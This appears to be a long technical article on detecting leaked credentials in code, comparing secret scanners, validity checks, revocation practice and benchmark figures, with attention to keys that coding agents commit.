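Rice both wrote the scanner and tested it, using a benchmarking script that Claude wrote after Samsung's own script failed to run. The code is public, and Rice acknowledges the weak points, including labels that seem wrong. Rice estimates that these could change the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.05 in either direction. The scanner's F1 was 0.892, compared with 0.776 using entropy only, so an error of that size would not eliminate the difference.

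Rice chose the cutoff of 2.5 after looking at how token efficiency was distributed in CredData, then tested it on the same data. The entropy cutoff of 3.5 was the one Gitleaks already used. A fairer test would choose both cutoffs on one set of repositories and compare them on another. A lower entropy cutoff would have raised recall, but precision was already only 21.1%, which left little room to lower the cutoff.

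CredData's recall figures are also probably too high for every scanner. The reviewers worked from what existing tools had reported, so the count leaves out any secret that all those tools missed.

To make CredData safe to publish, Samsung replaced the real values, in many cases with random strings of the same length and the same kinds of characters. If `winterboots24` had been in one of the repositories, the dataset might now contain thirteen random letters and digits in its place. Even `mcjrx4` may be a replacement for something more readable. Token efficiency is designed to recognise random strings, so these replacements probably make it look better on passwords than it is.

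Rice says that the new filter misses passwords made of ordinary words, such as `password123` and `chibearsfan123`, which the tokenizer handles much like normal text. The second has an entropy of 3.66, so the old filter would have kept it as a possible secret, but the new one discards it. The shop's `winterboots24` is also missed if "winter" or "boots" is on the word list. Changing the cutoff would not help much, because the evidence that the string is a password and not a product name is in the text next to it, `db_password`, and not in the string itself.

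### CredSweeper

CredSweeper's *Overall Architecture* describes a scanner that uses this evidence. Its rules first find candidates, and fixed filters remove the obvious false alarms. For most generic secrets, a trained model then classifies the remaining candidates.

The documentation uses the line `my_db_password = "NUU423cds"` as an example. A regular expression extracts the value, the variable name and the whole line. The program converts the value to lower case and pads it to 50 characters, or keeps only the last 50 if it is longer. A bidirectional LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence in both directions, turns those characters into 60 numbers. The program also computes 91 features of the line, the value, the variable name and the file name, such as whether the line contains a parenthesis or the file is written in C. The last layers of the network combine all 151 numbers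 into a probability, and CredSweeper reports the candidate if the probability exceeds a threshold that the user can change.

`NUU423cds` has nine characters, too few to pass an entropy cutoff of 3.5. `cackle!`, an English word with an exclamation mark, couldn't pass either. The sample output in CredSweeper's *Credential Sweeper* shows a probability of 0.993 for the line `password = "cackle!"`.

In an April 2022 test on the CredData dataset, Samsung measured 91.7% precision and 80.8% recall for CredSweeper. Gitleaks had 52.6% precision and 24.4% recall, and detect-secrets, another open-source scanner, had 14.2% precision and 38.1% recall. Samsung built both CredSweeper and the dataset, and the test included the data used to train CredSweeper's model, so the tool's scores partly reflect examples it had already learned from.

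These results and those for Betterleaks come from tests on different data, although Rice compares them. There were 4,583 secrets in Samsung's test and 12,374 in Rice's. Samsung has also revised its labels over time. An earlier edition of *CredData (Credential Dataset)* had 5,882 lines labeled as true in the same 19.5 million lines of code. A team choosing between the two scanners would learn more by running both on its own repositories.

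### A model that checks a coding agent's commits

The company Factory has trained classifiers for its coding agents, called Droids. *Droid Shield 2.0* (Sima, 2026) describes a scanner that checks for patterns and randomness and blocks suspicious commits, along with two fine-tuned language models. One model looks for secrets the scanner missed and issues a warning. The other reviews blocked commits and can clear false alarms. Factory masks the suspected secret before the second model sees it, so that model can use only the surrounding context.

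Factory tested the second model on 430 blocked lines from CredData repositories held out of training. Of these, 340 were false alarms and 90 were real secrets. The model cleared about 227 of the false alarms, which would have spared an agent two thirds of its needless stops, but it also cleared 13 of the real secrets. Factory chose this setting by weighting one missed secret the same as five avoided false alarms. A team with more valuable credentials might want a different ratio.

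The model that looks for missed secrets caught 87.8% of them and wrongly flagged 7.0% of harmless lines. Factory's test set contained equal numbers of secrets and harmless lines, but secrets are rare in practice. If only one line in a thousand contained a secret, 100,000 lines would produce about 88 correct warnings and 7,000 false ones, a precision of 1.2%. Sima makes the same point with a stricter setting, whose precision falls from about 96% on balanced data to about 2%. The actual share of lines containing secrets depends on how well an earlier filter selects the lines that the model checks, so Factory gives no precision figure for the model. At these error rates, such a model is useful for little more than warnings.

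### GitHub's model of October 2026

According to GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, GitHub first used a large language model to detect passwords by examining where each suspected password appeared and how the code used it. It later improved the step that verifies each candidate by extracting only the most telling context, such as whether the code passes the value to a database client or puts it in a login header. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that this removed 75.76% of a set of false alarms that customers had confirmed. The set contained no real secrets, so the test did not measure how many real secrets the new step would also remove.

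GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a more careful test. An experiment could go ahead only if recall stayed within a preset limit, however much precision improved. Under that condition, GitHub removed 95% of the false alarms in its test data. It has not said what the limit was, so readers can't tell how many secrets it was prepared to miss.

Running a large language model on every candidate is slow and expensive, though. On 7 October 2026 GitHub switched to a much cheaper model it had developed with Microsoft Applied Sciences. *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the design. Regular expressions still find the candidates. A fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a language model suited to classifying text, then scores each candidate based on the file path, the type of credential, the variable names and the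 surrounding code or text. If the score reaches a threshold, GitHub raises an alert or blocks the push. The shop's `winterboots24` has a good chance of being caught because its variable name and file both suggest a database password, but only if a regular expression captures it first.

GitHub trained the model on feedback on its product, candidates from real repositories, and synthetic examples of hard cases such as checksums, public keys and sample passwords in documentation. People checked and annotated some of the labels. Before dividing the data into training and test sets, the team grouped examples that came from the same repository or contained the same value, so that near-copies would not end up in both sets. Otherwise, the model could have scored well on the test set just by memorizing strings.

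The published quality figure is hard to interpret. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub's model for secret detection*, report that "weighted acceptance" rose by 11.5%. The name suggests that it measures how users respond to alerts, and a relative rise in such a measure can't be converted into precision or recall. User responses are also an imperfect guide to accuracy. As GitHub points out, a developer may close an alert after replacing the key, or to unblock other work, and neither means that the alert was false.

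The gains in speed and cost are much clearer. The new pipeline cut the median time for a scan after a push by 86%, and the cost of running the model by more than 98%, compared with the earlier language-model pipeline. To help achieve this, the team also stored each of the model's numbers in 8 bits, a common way to make a model faster. *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model now scores a batch of candidates in under two milliseconds. This is fast enough to run while a push is waiting, so GitHub could extend generic secret detection to push protection.

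GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) describes where customers can use the model and what they pay. The table shows these details as of the announcement.

| Where the model runs | What it can do | Availability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans after a push | Raise an alert | Automatic for customers who already had AI-detected password alerts | Included in the Secret Protection licence |
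| Push protection | Block the push | Private preview; an administrator must turn it on | AI Credits, even when it blocks nothing |
| The `/security-review` command in Copilot's command-line tool and app | Report findings before a commit or push | Private preview "soon"; off by default | AI Credits, but no Secret Protection licence |
| GitHub Enterprise Server 3.23, for companies that host GitHub themselves | Raise an alert | Coming in public preview | Included in the Secret Protection licence |

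GitHub planned to open the push check to more customers later in October. In November, Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ пишет код, ИИ за собой подтирает* that GitHub had a check for secrets in Copilot's command-line tool, developer kit and code review, though this may be separate from the push check.

Only push protection can stop a secret from reaching the server. A coding agent can run `/security-review` on its changes before committing them, which is better because it is earlier, but the command only reports what it finds. An agent that never runs it, or ignores the result, can still push. GitHub also tells agents not to turn on the paid checks or change a budget without explicit authorisation, so someone in the organisation has to enable those checks before leaving an agent to work alone.

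The push check could block many more secrets if it works as GitHub hopes. Push protection now blocks about 30% of the new secrets that GitHub detects, and the other 70% are already in the repository's history when an alert appears. GitHub estimated that the new model could more than double the number of secrets blocked, and published the estimate with its account of the model, Havens's *Secret protection must scale with software* (2026). If the total number detected stayed the same, the share blocked would rise to over 60%. The forecast comes from the company that sells the feature, was made while the push check was still in private preview, and leaves out the secrets that GitHub doesn't detect.

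## Checking whether a detected key still works, and revoking it

The filters and models described so far classify a string by its appearance and surroundings. For many keys, a scanner can get better evidence by trying to log in with the key. This is called a live check or validity check, and a key that passes it is called a live credential.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the shop's agent commits a GitHub token in a build script, and a detection rule matches it. A check then has four steps.

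1. The rule extracts the complete token.

2. The scanner builds a request that changes nothing. Here it can use a GET request, the kind that software uses to read data, to `https://api.github.com/user`, an address that returns the profile of the token's owner. The token goes into the request's `Authorization` header, as it would in normal use.

3. The scanner sends the request to GitHub.

4. The scanner reads the status code, a three-digit number in the reply, and labels the token live, dead or unknown.

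GitHub's security team used checks of this kind when it cleaned up the company's own repositories. Its sample script treats a 200 response as live and a 401 as invalid or revoked. It treats all other codes as unknown, including 403 and 429, because GitHub may have refused the request for another reason, such as too many requests in a short time. The team chose not to use working tokens to look into private repositories.

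The same status code can mean different things from different issuers. Leon, in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, gives the example of Zenscrape, which returns a 429 when a valid key has used up its allowance, so a 429 there means the key is live. Braintree, a payment company, returns a 200 to almost every request and reports whether the key is valid in the response body. A scanner therefore needs separate logic for each issuer, and someone has to update it when an issuer changes its API. Database passwords take more work to check, because the scanner must assemble a connection string, load the right driver and try to connect. An encryption error while connecting doesn't mean the password is wrong.

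Some secrets can be checked only with a second piece of information. Checking an Amazon key requires both halves of the pair, because the secret half signs the request. Checking a Databricks token requires the web address of the customer's workspace. In July, GitHub announced in *Secret scanning extended metadata and multipart validation* (2026) that it now checks such combinations when it can find the other part.

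### How three scanners report the result

TruffleHog, GitHub and Betterleaks all follow these steps but use different labels. The table draws on Truffle Security's *TruffleHog*, GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* and Rice's *Express YourCELf*.

| | TruffleHog | GitHub | Betterleaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check is defined | In each built-in detector | In GitHub's own service | In the detection rule, so users can write their own |
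| The key works | Verified | Active | Valid |
| The issuer rejects it | Unverified | Inactive | Invalid, or revoked if the issuer recognises it as a former key |
| The check fails | Unknown | Unknown | Error or unknown |
| No check took place | Unverified | Unknown | Needs validation, if other evidence is strong |

TruffleHog's "unverified" label covers both dead keys and keys that nobody has tested. GitHub's "unknown" status covers both failed checks, which are worth repeating, and types of secret that GitHub can't check. By default, GitHub checks only its own tokens, and an organisation has to turn on checks for tokens from other issuers. According to *About validity checks*, GitHub usually sends GET requests and picks the least intrusive endpoint, avoiding any that return personal information.

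Users who write their own checks can misclassify tokens. Rice's example for a GitHub App token counts a 403 as invalid, while GitHub's script counts it as unknown. If GitHub sent a 403 because the scanner had made too many requests, Rice's version would label a live token invalid. Rice describes the example as simplified, but users may still copy it. A 403 should count as unknown unless the issuer clearly documents another meaning.

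The number of issuers is the main obstacle to wider coverage. GitHub introduced validity checks in 2023, starting with the types of secret it saw leaked most often. At one stage it could validate roughly 80% of new alerts, according to GitHub's *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot*. That figure excludes secrets that GitHub's scanner missed, since they produced no alerts.

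In 2025 GitHub used its Copilot coding agent to add checks for less common types of key. Engineers researched each issuer and chose the address for the check, the agent wrote the code, and people reviewed it. GitHub then ran each new check for a while without saving the results, because the issuers' documentation often differed from how their APIs behaved. GitHub had needed several months to cover 32 types from partner companies, but with the agent, two interns added almost 90 more in a few weeks.

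GitHub had people do the research because Copilot could not reliably find the least intrusive address. Copilot also missed details in documentation that its instructions linked to. A team that has an agent write checks for Betterleaks would benefit from dividing the work the same way, since a badly chosen address could change data or incur charges. GitHub doesn't report how much the new checks raised the 80% figure.

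### Running checks on an agent's work

Some coding agents run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that may have no network access. Without network access, a scanner inside the sandbox can't contact a key's issuer to check whether the key still works. GitLab's *Validity checks* lists outbound access to the issuers' APIs as a requirement.

TruffleHog can fail silently in an offline sandbox. With `--results=verified`, it reports only keys that an issuer has confirmed. Offline, every check fails and every key becomes "unknown", so the scanner reports nothing, just as it would for a clean commit. Truffle Security's example for automated builds avoids this by using `--results=verified,unknown`. But adding `--no-verification` turns checks off and makes the findings "unverified", which `--results=verified,unknown` also hides.

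Opening the sandbox to hundreds of issuers would let the agent use any key it had read. It is safer to match patterns inside the sandbox and run the checks outside it, for example on the code host. TruffleHog can also send its checks to an endpoint that the team runs.

Every check adds at least one exchange with a remote server. The delay hardly matters on a pull request, but it does in a hook that runs before each command. Repeated checks can also lock the account the key belongs to. TruffleHog therefore caches each result for up to three hours. According to Truffle Security's *Verification caching*, it stores a hash instead of the secret, and nobody can practically recover a random key from that hash. However, each scanner process has its own cache and loses it on exit. If a hook starts a new TruffleHog process for each commit and the agent retries a blocked commit twenty times, the issuer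 may receive twenty login attempts.

A check also sends the key over the network. This is usually harmless because the issuer already has the key, but the scanner has to pick the right issuer. *Contributor Spotlight* (Ayrey, 2024) describes a flaw that the security researcher Helena Rosenzweig found in TruffleHog. If two companies used the same key format and their keywords overlapped, TruffleHog could send one company's key to the other. Since version 3.67.0, TruffleHog has by default skipped the check when a key matches more than one detector. This is safer, but it leaves some live keys unverified.

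Ayrey also describes an attack through a database address, which determines the server the scanner connects to. Researchers at the security company Assetnote showed that a crafted MySQL address could make TruffleHog send a file from its own machine to an attacker's server. Version 3.68.5 fixed this. Coding agents often bring in text from strangers, such as packages and web pages, so a scanner that checks database passwords shouldn't run on a machine with valuable files.

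Monitoring software may also flag TruffleHog, because attackers use it to find keys. Elastic's *Credential Access via TruffleHog Execution* describes a rule for detecting this, with response steps that include isolating the machine and terminating both TruffleHog and the process that started it. In an unattended run, that process could be the agent. A team should register TruffleHog as an approved use before installing it in an agent's hook.

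The last choice is what to do with an "unknown" result. Microsoft's *Hunting Living Secrets* (2025) warns that unknown does not mean safe and suggests three questions: how much damage the secret could do, how sensitive the data behind it is, and how much work it would be to replace. If two or more of the answers point towards risk, Microsoft advises treating the secret as live. An unattended agent has nobody to answer these questions, so the team has to settle them beforehand. The shop could use a policy like this one:

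| Result | When the agent commits or pushes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Block | Revoke and replace |
| Dead | Allow, with a warning | Check whether anyone used the key before it stopped working |
| Unknown because the check failed | Block if the key could open a production system | Retry, and treat as live if the check keeps failing |
| Unknown because no check exists | Block if the file or variable name points to production; otherwise warn | A person decides, or the shop tests the secret itself |

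GitGuardian's hooks already let through keys that no longer work. *Set your own validity status on a secret* (2026) introduced a way, in August, for customers to check secrets for internal systems that GitGuardian can't reach and send back the result. The shop could use it for `winterboots24`, the password to its own database.

### Whether to act only on live keys

Some teams go further and ignore every finding that a check hasn't confirmed. The argument for this is precision, since a string that the issuer accepts as a key is almost certainly a real one. Leon recalls that in 2019 scanners relied on regular expressions and entropy and produced so many false alarms that security teams wanted to see only live credentials.

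GitHub's clean-up began with more than 20,000 alerts, about 90% of which turned out not to be valid. But roughly 18,000 of the alerts came from five repositories full of test data and fake keys, and GitHub closed most of these by repository and pattern before it began its validity checks. A company that doesn't build a secret scanner probably has fewer fake keys in its code. GitHub didn't discard every alert it couldn't confirm. People examined the remaining alerts one at a time, and the whole project took nine months.

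The case against acting only on confirmed keys comes mainly from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (March 2026), which reports that a team with this policy would ignore 46% of critical secrets. It also reports that generic secrets figure in 35% of critical incidents and 51% of incidents rated high or critical. Most generic secrets have no known issuer to check them with, so this policy drops nearly all of them.

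GitGuardian calls a secret "critical" if it scores 85 or more out of 100 on the company's own risk scale, which combines the secret's context with other data about it. The figures are therefore based on predicted harm rather than actual break-ins. Both companies have a commercial reason for their views, since GitGuardian sells generic detection and the risk scores, and Truffle Security sells a scanner built around live checks.

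The 46% may also be too high because GitGuardian analysed incidents that were still open in its business customers' accounts. If those customers tended to fix confirmed live keys first and close those incidents, the ones still open would include an unusually large share of secrets that nobody can check.

However, of 1.3 million secrets that GitGuardian could not check in the same report, it rated only 17,000 critical and another 80,000 high-risk. About one in 76 was critical, so a team that investigated all of them equally would spend most of its time on unimportant ones. GitGuardian also rates about 10% of live keys as inherently low-impact, such as tokens for test environments.

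Both sets of figures support using validity to prioritize findings rather than discard them. The shop would deal with live keys first, then the unchecked ones, prioritized by what they seem to give access to. Under a live-only policy, it would miss `winterboots24`, the password to the customer database.

### The order of work after a real finding

Suppose no scanner caught the shop's Stripe key before the agent pushed it to a public repository. The shop then has to revoke the key, replace it, remove it from the repository's history, and check whether anyone used it.

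Revoking comes first because it is the only step that makes existing copies useless. A GitGuardian blog post instead advises teams to find out what the secret gives access to, check the logs and work out what will break before replacing anything. That makes sense for a key in a private repository, where the shop can start using a new key before cancelling the old one, so payments aren't interrupted. But a thief could be using a publicly exposed key while the team investigates. For high-risk secrets exposed in public, GitGuardian's documentation allows two to five minutes for assessment and five to ten for revocation.

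GitHub's alert for a detected GitHub token shows details about the token, including when someone last used it. These are worth copying before revoking the token, because GitHub removes them from the alert once the token stops working.

**Replace.** The shop creates a new key, updates every program that used the old one and tests that payments work. This is easier if programs fetch their keys from a central store. HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets* points users to a Vault agent that retrieves secrets automatically. The shop's coding agent can change the code, but it shouldn't receive the new key in its prompt, or the key will end up in the same transcripts as the old one. After the switch, someone should run the validity check again to confirm that the old key no longer works. A TruffleHog process that has been running since the earlier check may still show the old result from memory.

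Tools such as BFG Repo-Cleaner can remove a key from a repository's history by rewriting the commits that contain it, but this changes the commits' identifiers and breaks open pull requests. Copies can also remain in forks and clones, and The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* mentions cached pages and pull requests as well. For these reasons, GitHub sometimes leaves a revoked secret in the history. It generally advises against deleting the repository, because that would destroy evidence that investigators might need.

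Cleaning up leaked secrets can create new copies of them. GitHub's team had to avoid opening issues or pushing commits that contained the secrets it was removing. A coding agent told to report a leaked key could easily paste the key into the report, so the scanner should mask the key before passing the finding on.

To find out whether anyone misused the key, the shop looks through Stripe's records for payments, refunds or other requests it can't explain, starting from when the agent pushed the key. If the key could also change code or builds, the shop also has to search the code host's records. GitHub suggests checking its audit logs, the record of pushes and the logs of automated builds. This check is necessary even if the key no longer worked when the scanner found it, because someone may have used it before then.

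### When the issuer revokes the key

Many owners leave leaked keys working for years. Each year, GitGuardian retests a set of secrets from public commits that it confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian sends free email alerts to people who commit secrets publicly, so many of these owners had probably received a warning. GitGuardian attributes the inaction to the difficulty of replacing a key that a team has copied into build systems, container images and several repositories, where doing nothing is least likely to break anything.

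The 64% covers only keys that were still valid when GitGuardian first tested them. It excludes keys that an owner or issuer had already revoked, so it isn't the share of all leaked keys that stay live for years.

The company that issued a leaked token can act without waiting for the token's owner. When GitHub's scanner finds certain types of token in a public repository, GitHub notifies the issuer through its partner programme. The issuer decides how to respond and may revoke the token, restrict it or just inform the customer. GitHub also automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in public repositories.

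GitLab says it reports a leaked credential by sending it to the issuer's API in a digitally signed request. The issuer fetches GitLab's public key to verify that the request came from GitLab, then deals with the credential and returns a status code. Rice plans to let Betterleaks users revoke keys automatically as well, where the issuer has an API for it.

Automatic revocation is fast, but it can stop a program without warning. If an issuer cancelled the key used for the shop's card payments, customers could not pay until someone installed a new one. That is usually better than letting a thief use the key, though the shop should know in advance who can issue the replacement.

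GitHub's partner programme also doesn't cover private repositories, where many companies' agents do most of their work, and no outside company can revoke the password to the shop's database. In those cases, someone inside the organisation has to revoke the credential. During its own clean-up, GitHub often had trouble finding that person because many repositories had no clear owner. A team can avoid the search by recording an owner for every key before giving an agent access to it.

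## Estimating what share of leaked keys a scanner catches

Owners who revoke a leaked key by hand take about 40 days on average, and one secret in five stays valid for more than 90 days, according to GitHub figures that Pogorelec reports. Preventing a leak takes much less work than dealing with one afterward, so a team choosing a scanner will want to know what share of leaks it would stop.

Three published measures each seem to give the share of leaked keys a scanner catches, and people often confuse them. Benchmark recall is the share of known secrets in a test collection that a scanner reports. The effect of blocking is how far leaks fall once a code host starts refusing pushes that contain secrets. The make-up of exposed keys is how many of the keys now in public code belong to types the scanner recognises. A scanner with 88% recall prevents no leaks if it only sends alerts after the push.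 Even if blocking stops every key of the types the scanner recognises, it prevents few leaks when most are of other types.

### The 2023 test of nine scanners

The 88% is Gitleaks' score in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public GitHub repositories. Two people had labelled 97,479 suspicious strings by hand and judged 15,084 of them to be real secrets. Only 4,457 of those were distinct, because the same secret can appear in several commits and files.

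The team measured recall in two ways. Recall by location is the share of the 15,084 secrets that a scanner reported in the right commit, file and line. Recall by unique secret is the share of the 4,457 unique secrets that it reported at least once, anywhere in the repository. The table shows the four best-known scanners and SpectralOps, a commercial one. In the table, ggshield is GitGuardian's command-line scanner.

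| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall by location | Recall by unique secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | under 1% | not measured | 67% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 31% | 52% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 23% | 46% |
| GitHub | 1,721 | 75% | 3% | 36% |

The other four scanners found between 17% and 48% of the unique secrets, with precision of 25% or less. TruffleHog's precision was 6% without live checks. With live checks on, its precision rose to 90%, but it reported only 611 secrets.

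GitHub's recall by location and its recall by unique secret are far apart because it raised so few alerts. With one location per alert, its 1,721 alerts could match at most 11% of the 15,084 locations. Recall by location matters to someone who has to delete every copy of a secret, but recall by unique secret is more useful for deciding which keys to revoke.

People who quote the study tend to pick one number. *AssetHarvester* (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024) gives GitHub's scanner 3% recall without mentioning the 36%. GitHub quotes the scanner's 75% precision and adds that "it's not that GitHub is finding fewer secrets", although the scanner found 1,606 unique secrets in this test and Gitleaks found 3,901.

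Even the 36% may be too high. GitHub's scanner raised 1,292 correct alerts but got credit for 1,606 unique secrets, so some alerts must have counted for more than one. The likely cause is the matching method. Because scanners print the same secret in different ways, the team accepted any reported string that was similar enough to a labelled one, and one of its two similarity measures gives higher scores to strings that begin alike. Private keys all begin alike, as do many API keys from the same company. A manual check of 100 reported strings per scanner found that the method labelled 97% correctly, but it didn't test whether one report was credited with several secrets. The problem could inflate unique-secret recall for any of the nine scanners.

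### How the benchmark favours two of the scanners

SecretBench consists of strings that Gitleaks and TruffleHog flagged and people then labelled. A real secret that both scanners missed is therefore not in the benchmark, and neither loses recall for missing it. If ggshield finds that secret, the test counts it as a false alarm. CredData has the same weakness.

This makes Gitleaks' 88% hard to interpret. The benchmark used different settings or versions from the test, since otherwise Gitleaks and TruffleHog would have scored even higher. Their scores still measure how well they find the kinds of secret they were already built to detect. The other seven scanners had no such advantage, so their precision and recall could both be higher in practice.

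Basak and colleagues also report that TruffleHog found 76% of the unique secrets that ggshield found, while Gitleaks found only 18%. The 18% can't be right if it refers to the 4,457 unique secrets, because Gitleaks missed just 556 of those and so must have found at least 1,512 (73%) of ggshield's 2,068. Perhaps the 18% comes from comparing the strings exactly as each scanner printed them, so that a private key on one line and the same key on several lines count as different.

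Basak and colleagues advise running a second scanner, which is reasonable, but their test can't show how much it would add. TruffleHog found 438 unique secrets that neither Gitleaks nor ggshield did. If these are among the 4,457, running Gitleaks and TruffleHog together would raise recall from 88% to at least 97%. But the benchmark contains only what those two scanners had reported, so a combined score near 100% is almost guaranteed.

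### Recall depends on the type of secret

Scores differ greatly between categories, which the overall figures don't show. This table gives recall by unique secret and leaves out usernames, of which there were only two.

| Category | Unique secrets | Gitleaks | TruffleHog | ggshield | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private keys | 2,800 | 99% | 59% | 53% | 33% |
| API keys and secrets | 641 | 75% | 33% | 44% | 38% |
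| Authentication keys and tokens | 537 | 56% | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Other | 219 | 74% | 28% | 6% | 36% |
| Generic secrets | 132 | 94% | 14% | 58% | 42% |
| Database and server addresses | 66 | 41% | 98% | 59% | 67% |
| Passwords | 60 | 85% | 17% | 15% | 23% |

Private keys make up 63% of the unique secrets, so they largely determine the overall recall scores. Without them, recall is 69% for Gitleaks, 42% for GitHub, 41% for TruffleHog and 36% for ggshield, and TruffleHog's 16-point overall lead over GitHub disappears. For a project that keeps few private keys in its files, the rows that match its own credentials are more useful than the overall scores.

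For the shop, the bottom two rows matter most. TruffleHog found 65 of the 66 database and server addresses, which usually contain a password, but only 10 of the 60 separate passwords. Gitleaks found 51 of the passwords but only 27 of the addresses. The Gitleaks of 2023 would therefore have been the better choice if the shop's agent writes the database password on its own line, as in `db_password: winterboots24`, and TruffleHog would have been better if the agent writes a full connection string. Each row has too few examples for smaller differences than these to mean much.

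"Real" secrets also differ in how much harm a leak could do. *AssetHarvester*, by Basak and colleagues, contrasts a complicated password that only opens a test database on the developer's own machine with the password `123456`, which protects a customer database on a public address. Recall counts both equally, though only the second would help a thief on the internet.

### Later tests

The 2023 scores are largely out of date because Basak and colleagues used Gitleaks 8.2.7 and TruffleHog 3.18.0, and both scanners have had years of new rules since. Two comparisons from 2026 used other kinds of text.

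*IssueGuard* (2026) tests scanners on GitHub issue reports. TruffleHog had 93.9% recall and 55.4% precision, and Gitleaks had 90.2% recall and 49.1% precision. The paper's own tool, a language model trained for this task, had 92.9% recall and 92.5% precision.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compares nine scanners on 194 credentials that running web applications exposed to their visitors. Among the scanners designed for stored files, TruffleHog found the most, with 71 (36.6%). SecretSifter, which is designed for running applications, found 151 (77.8%). Claude Opus found 166, but it had also helped compile the list of 194, so the paper treats its score as a reference point and doesn't rank it. Gitleaks and TruffleHog similarly helped compile SecretBench, but its rankings include both.

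TruffleHog's recall was 52%, 94% or 37%, depending on the test. The tests used different versions of the scanner on different kinds of text, and Mishra found that a scanner's recall can change a lot even when only the other credentials in the test file change. None of the three figures applies to TruffleHog in general, so a team that wants a recall figure for its own project has to measure it there.

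### What happened when GitHub began blocking

Recall also doesn't measure what happens after a scanner finds a secret. GitHub's push protection gives better evidence on prevention. Since 29 February 2024, when it was turned on by default for public repositories, GitHub has refused any push to them that contains a recognised secret, unless the developer bypasses the block.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) examines leaked keys in The Stack v3, a collection of public code for training language models. The collection holds about 58.5 billion files from 224,553,295 GitHub repositories, as they stood when the crawl ended on 7 August 2025. On 27 and 28 July 2026, the company tested each key it had found against the service that issued it, and 543,699 still worked.

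The collection has no commit history, so Truffle Security used the date a file was last changed as the leak date. If a key appeared in several files or forks, Truffle Security used the earliest date. By this method, 343,856 of the live keys leaked before default blocking and 199,843 after.

Truffle Security compares periods by the number of live keys per million files, because the amount of public code was growing fast. The collection has 451 million files last changed in 2014 and 10.4 billion last changed in 2024. Without this adjustment, default blocking would appear to have made things worse, since about 8,200 of the surviving keys leaked each month in the year before it began and about 11,600 leaked each month afterwards.

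The company also separated the key types that push protection blocks by default from those it doesn't. The rate at which keys of the blocked types reached public code roughly halved. Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026), a news report on the study, reports a fall of about 53% in the 12 months around the start of default blocking.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the same months could have affected it. Several features of the data probably make the measured fall too small:

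- Someone may have committed a key in 2022 and edited the same file in 2025. The key then counts as a leak that happened after default blocking.
- Some owners already used push protection, which had been available for public repositories since May 2023. And according to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024), default blocking began as a rollout that week, so it may not have reached everyone at once.
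- Owners have had longer to revoke older keys or delete them from the main branch. This lowers the count for the earlier period.

Other changes could make the fall look too large. If the 53% counts only live keys, and issuers started to cancel more of the recognised types automatically in 2024, fewer of those keys would still work today even if just as many had reached public code. Adding many new files with few secrets, such as generated code, would also lower the rate per million files.

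The unrecognised types allow a rough check on that last possibility, because a surge in files would lower their rate too, while blocking wouldn't. The rate for all live keys rose from 11.09 per million files in 2023 to 11.62 in 2025. If half the keys from 2023 were of recognised types and the rate for those types then halved, the rate for unrecognised types must have risen by about 60%, so a general decline can't explain the halving.

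Part of the rise in unrecognised types is probably real. Truffle Security found 31,374 live keys for Google's Gemini models. Push protection doesn't block these keys, and half of them leaked in February 2025 or later. But some of the rise may only reflect the keys' age, because owners had less time to revoke a key leaked in 2025 than one leaked in 2023. For the same reason, the company's claim that 2025 was the worst year for leaks in the collection is less certain.

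Push protection recognises the format of every key in the blocked group, yet about half got through. Some developers bypassed the block. Others may have pushed a key to a private repository and made the repository public later, so default blocking never applied.

Developers have not become noticeably more careful since blocking began. Pogorelec reports that GitHub screened 2.84 times as many public pushes in the second quarter of 2026 as it had two years earlier, and that the number containing a recognised secret grew 2.59-fold. GitHub found no statistically detectable trend in the share of pushes with secrets. If the block has stopped the same proportion throughout, the number of recognised keys that get past it has also grown about 2.6-fold.

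### Which keys are still exposed

Of the 543,699 live keys, 51.8% belong to types that GitHub does not block from public repositories by default. Its default settings block the largest group, 69,041 Google Cloud service account credentials, but not the next two, 51,067 MongoDB connection strings and 33,343 Google API keys.

The 51.8% describes only keys that still work, so it isn't the share of all leaks that push protection can't recognise. Figures that Linuxiac reports from the study show that the share of leaked keys that still work ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the type of key.

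| Type | Found in the collection | Still live | Share still live |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm tokens | 101,886 | 1 | 0.001% |
| GitHub tokens | 73,048 | 260 | 0.4% |
| Hugging Face tokens | 30,437 | 15 | 0.05% |
| MySQL credentials | 2,421 | 1,806 | 75% |
| PostgreSQL connection strings | 12,985 | 11,465 | 88% |

Truffle Security attributes much of the difference to automatic revocation, which database passwords rarely have. Among the npm, GitHub, MySQL and PostgreSQL credentials in the collection, the two database types make up 8% of those found but 98% of the live ones. Some of the dead tokens may have been samples that never worked, but that probably doesn't explain a difference this large. Counting only live keys therefore makes the recognised types look rarer among leaks than they are.

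There is also an error in the other direction, because the 543,699 leave out working secrets that a live check can't test, such as the password to a company's internal database. Nearly all of these are of unrecognised types, so leaving them out makes the recognised types look more common than they are.

GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025) doesn't depend on live checks in this way. It classifies 58% of all detected leaks as generic, and it found that push protection had no effect on leaks of MySQL and MongoDB credentials. The generic share rose sharply from the year before, but GitGuardian had just introduced AI features that detect more generic secrets, so the figure depends partly on what its scanner could find that year.

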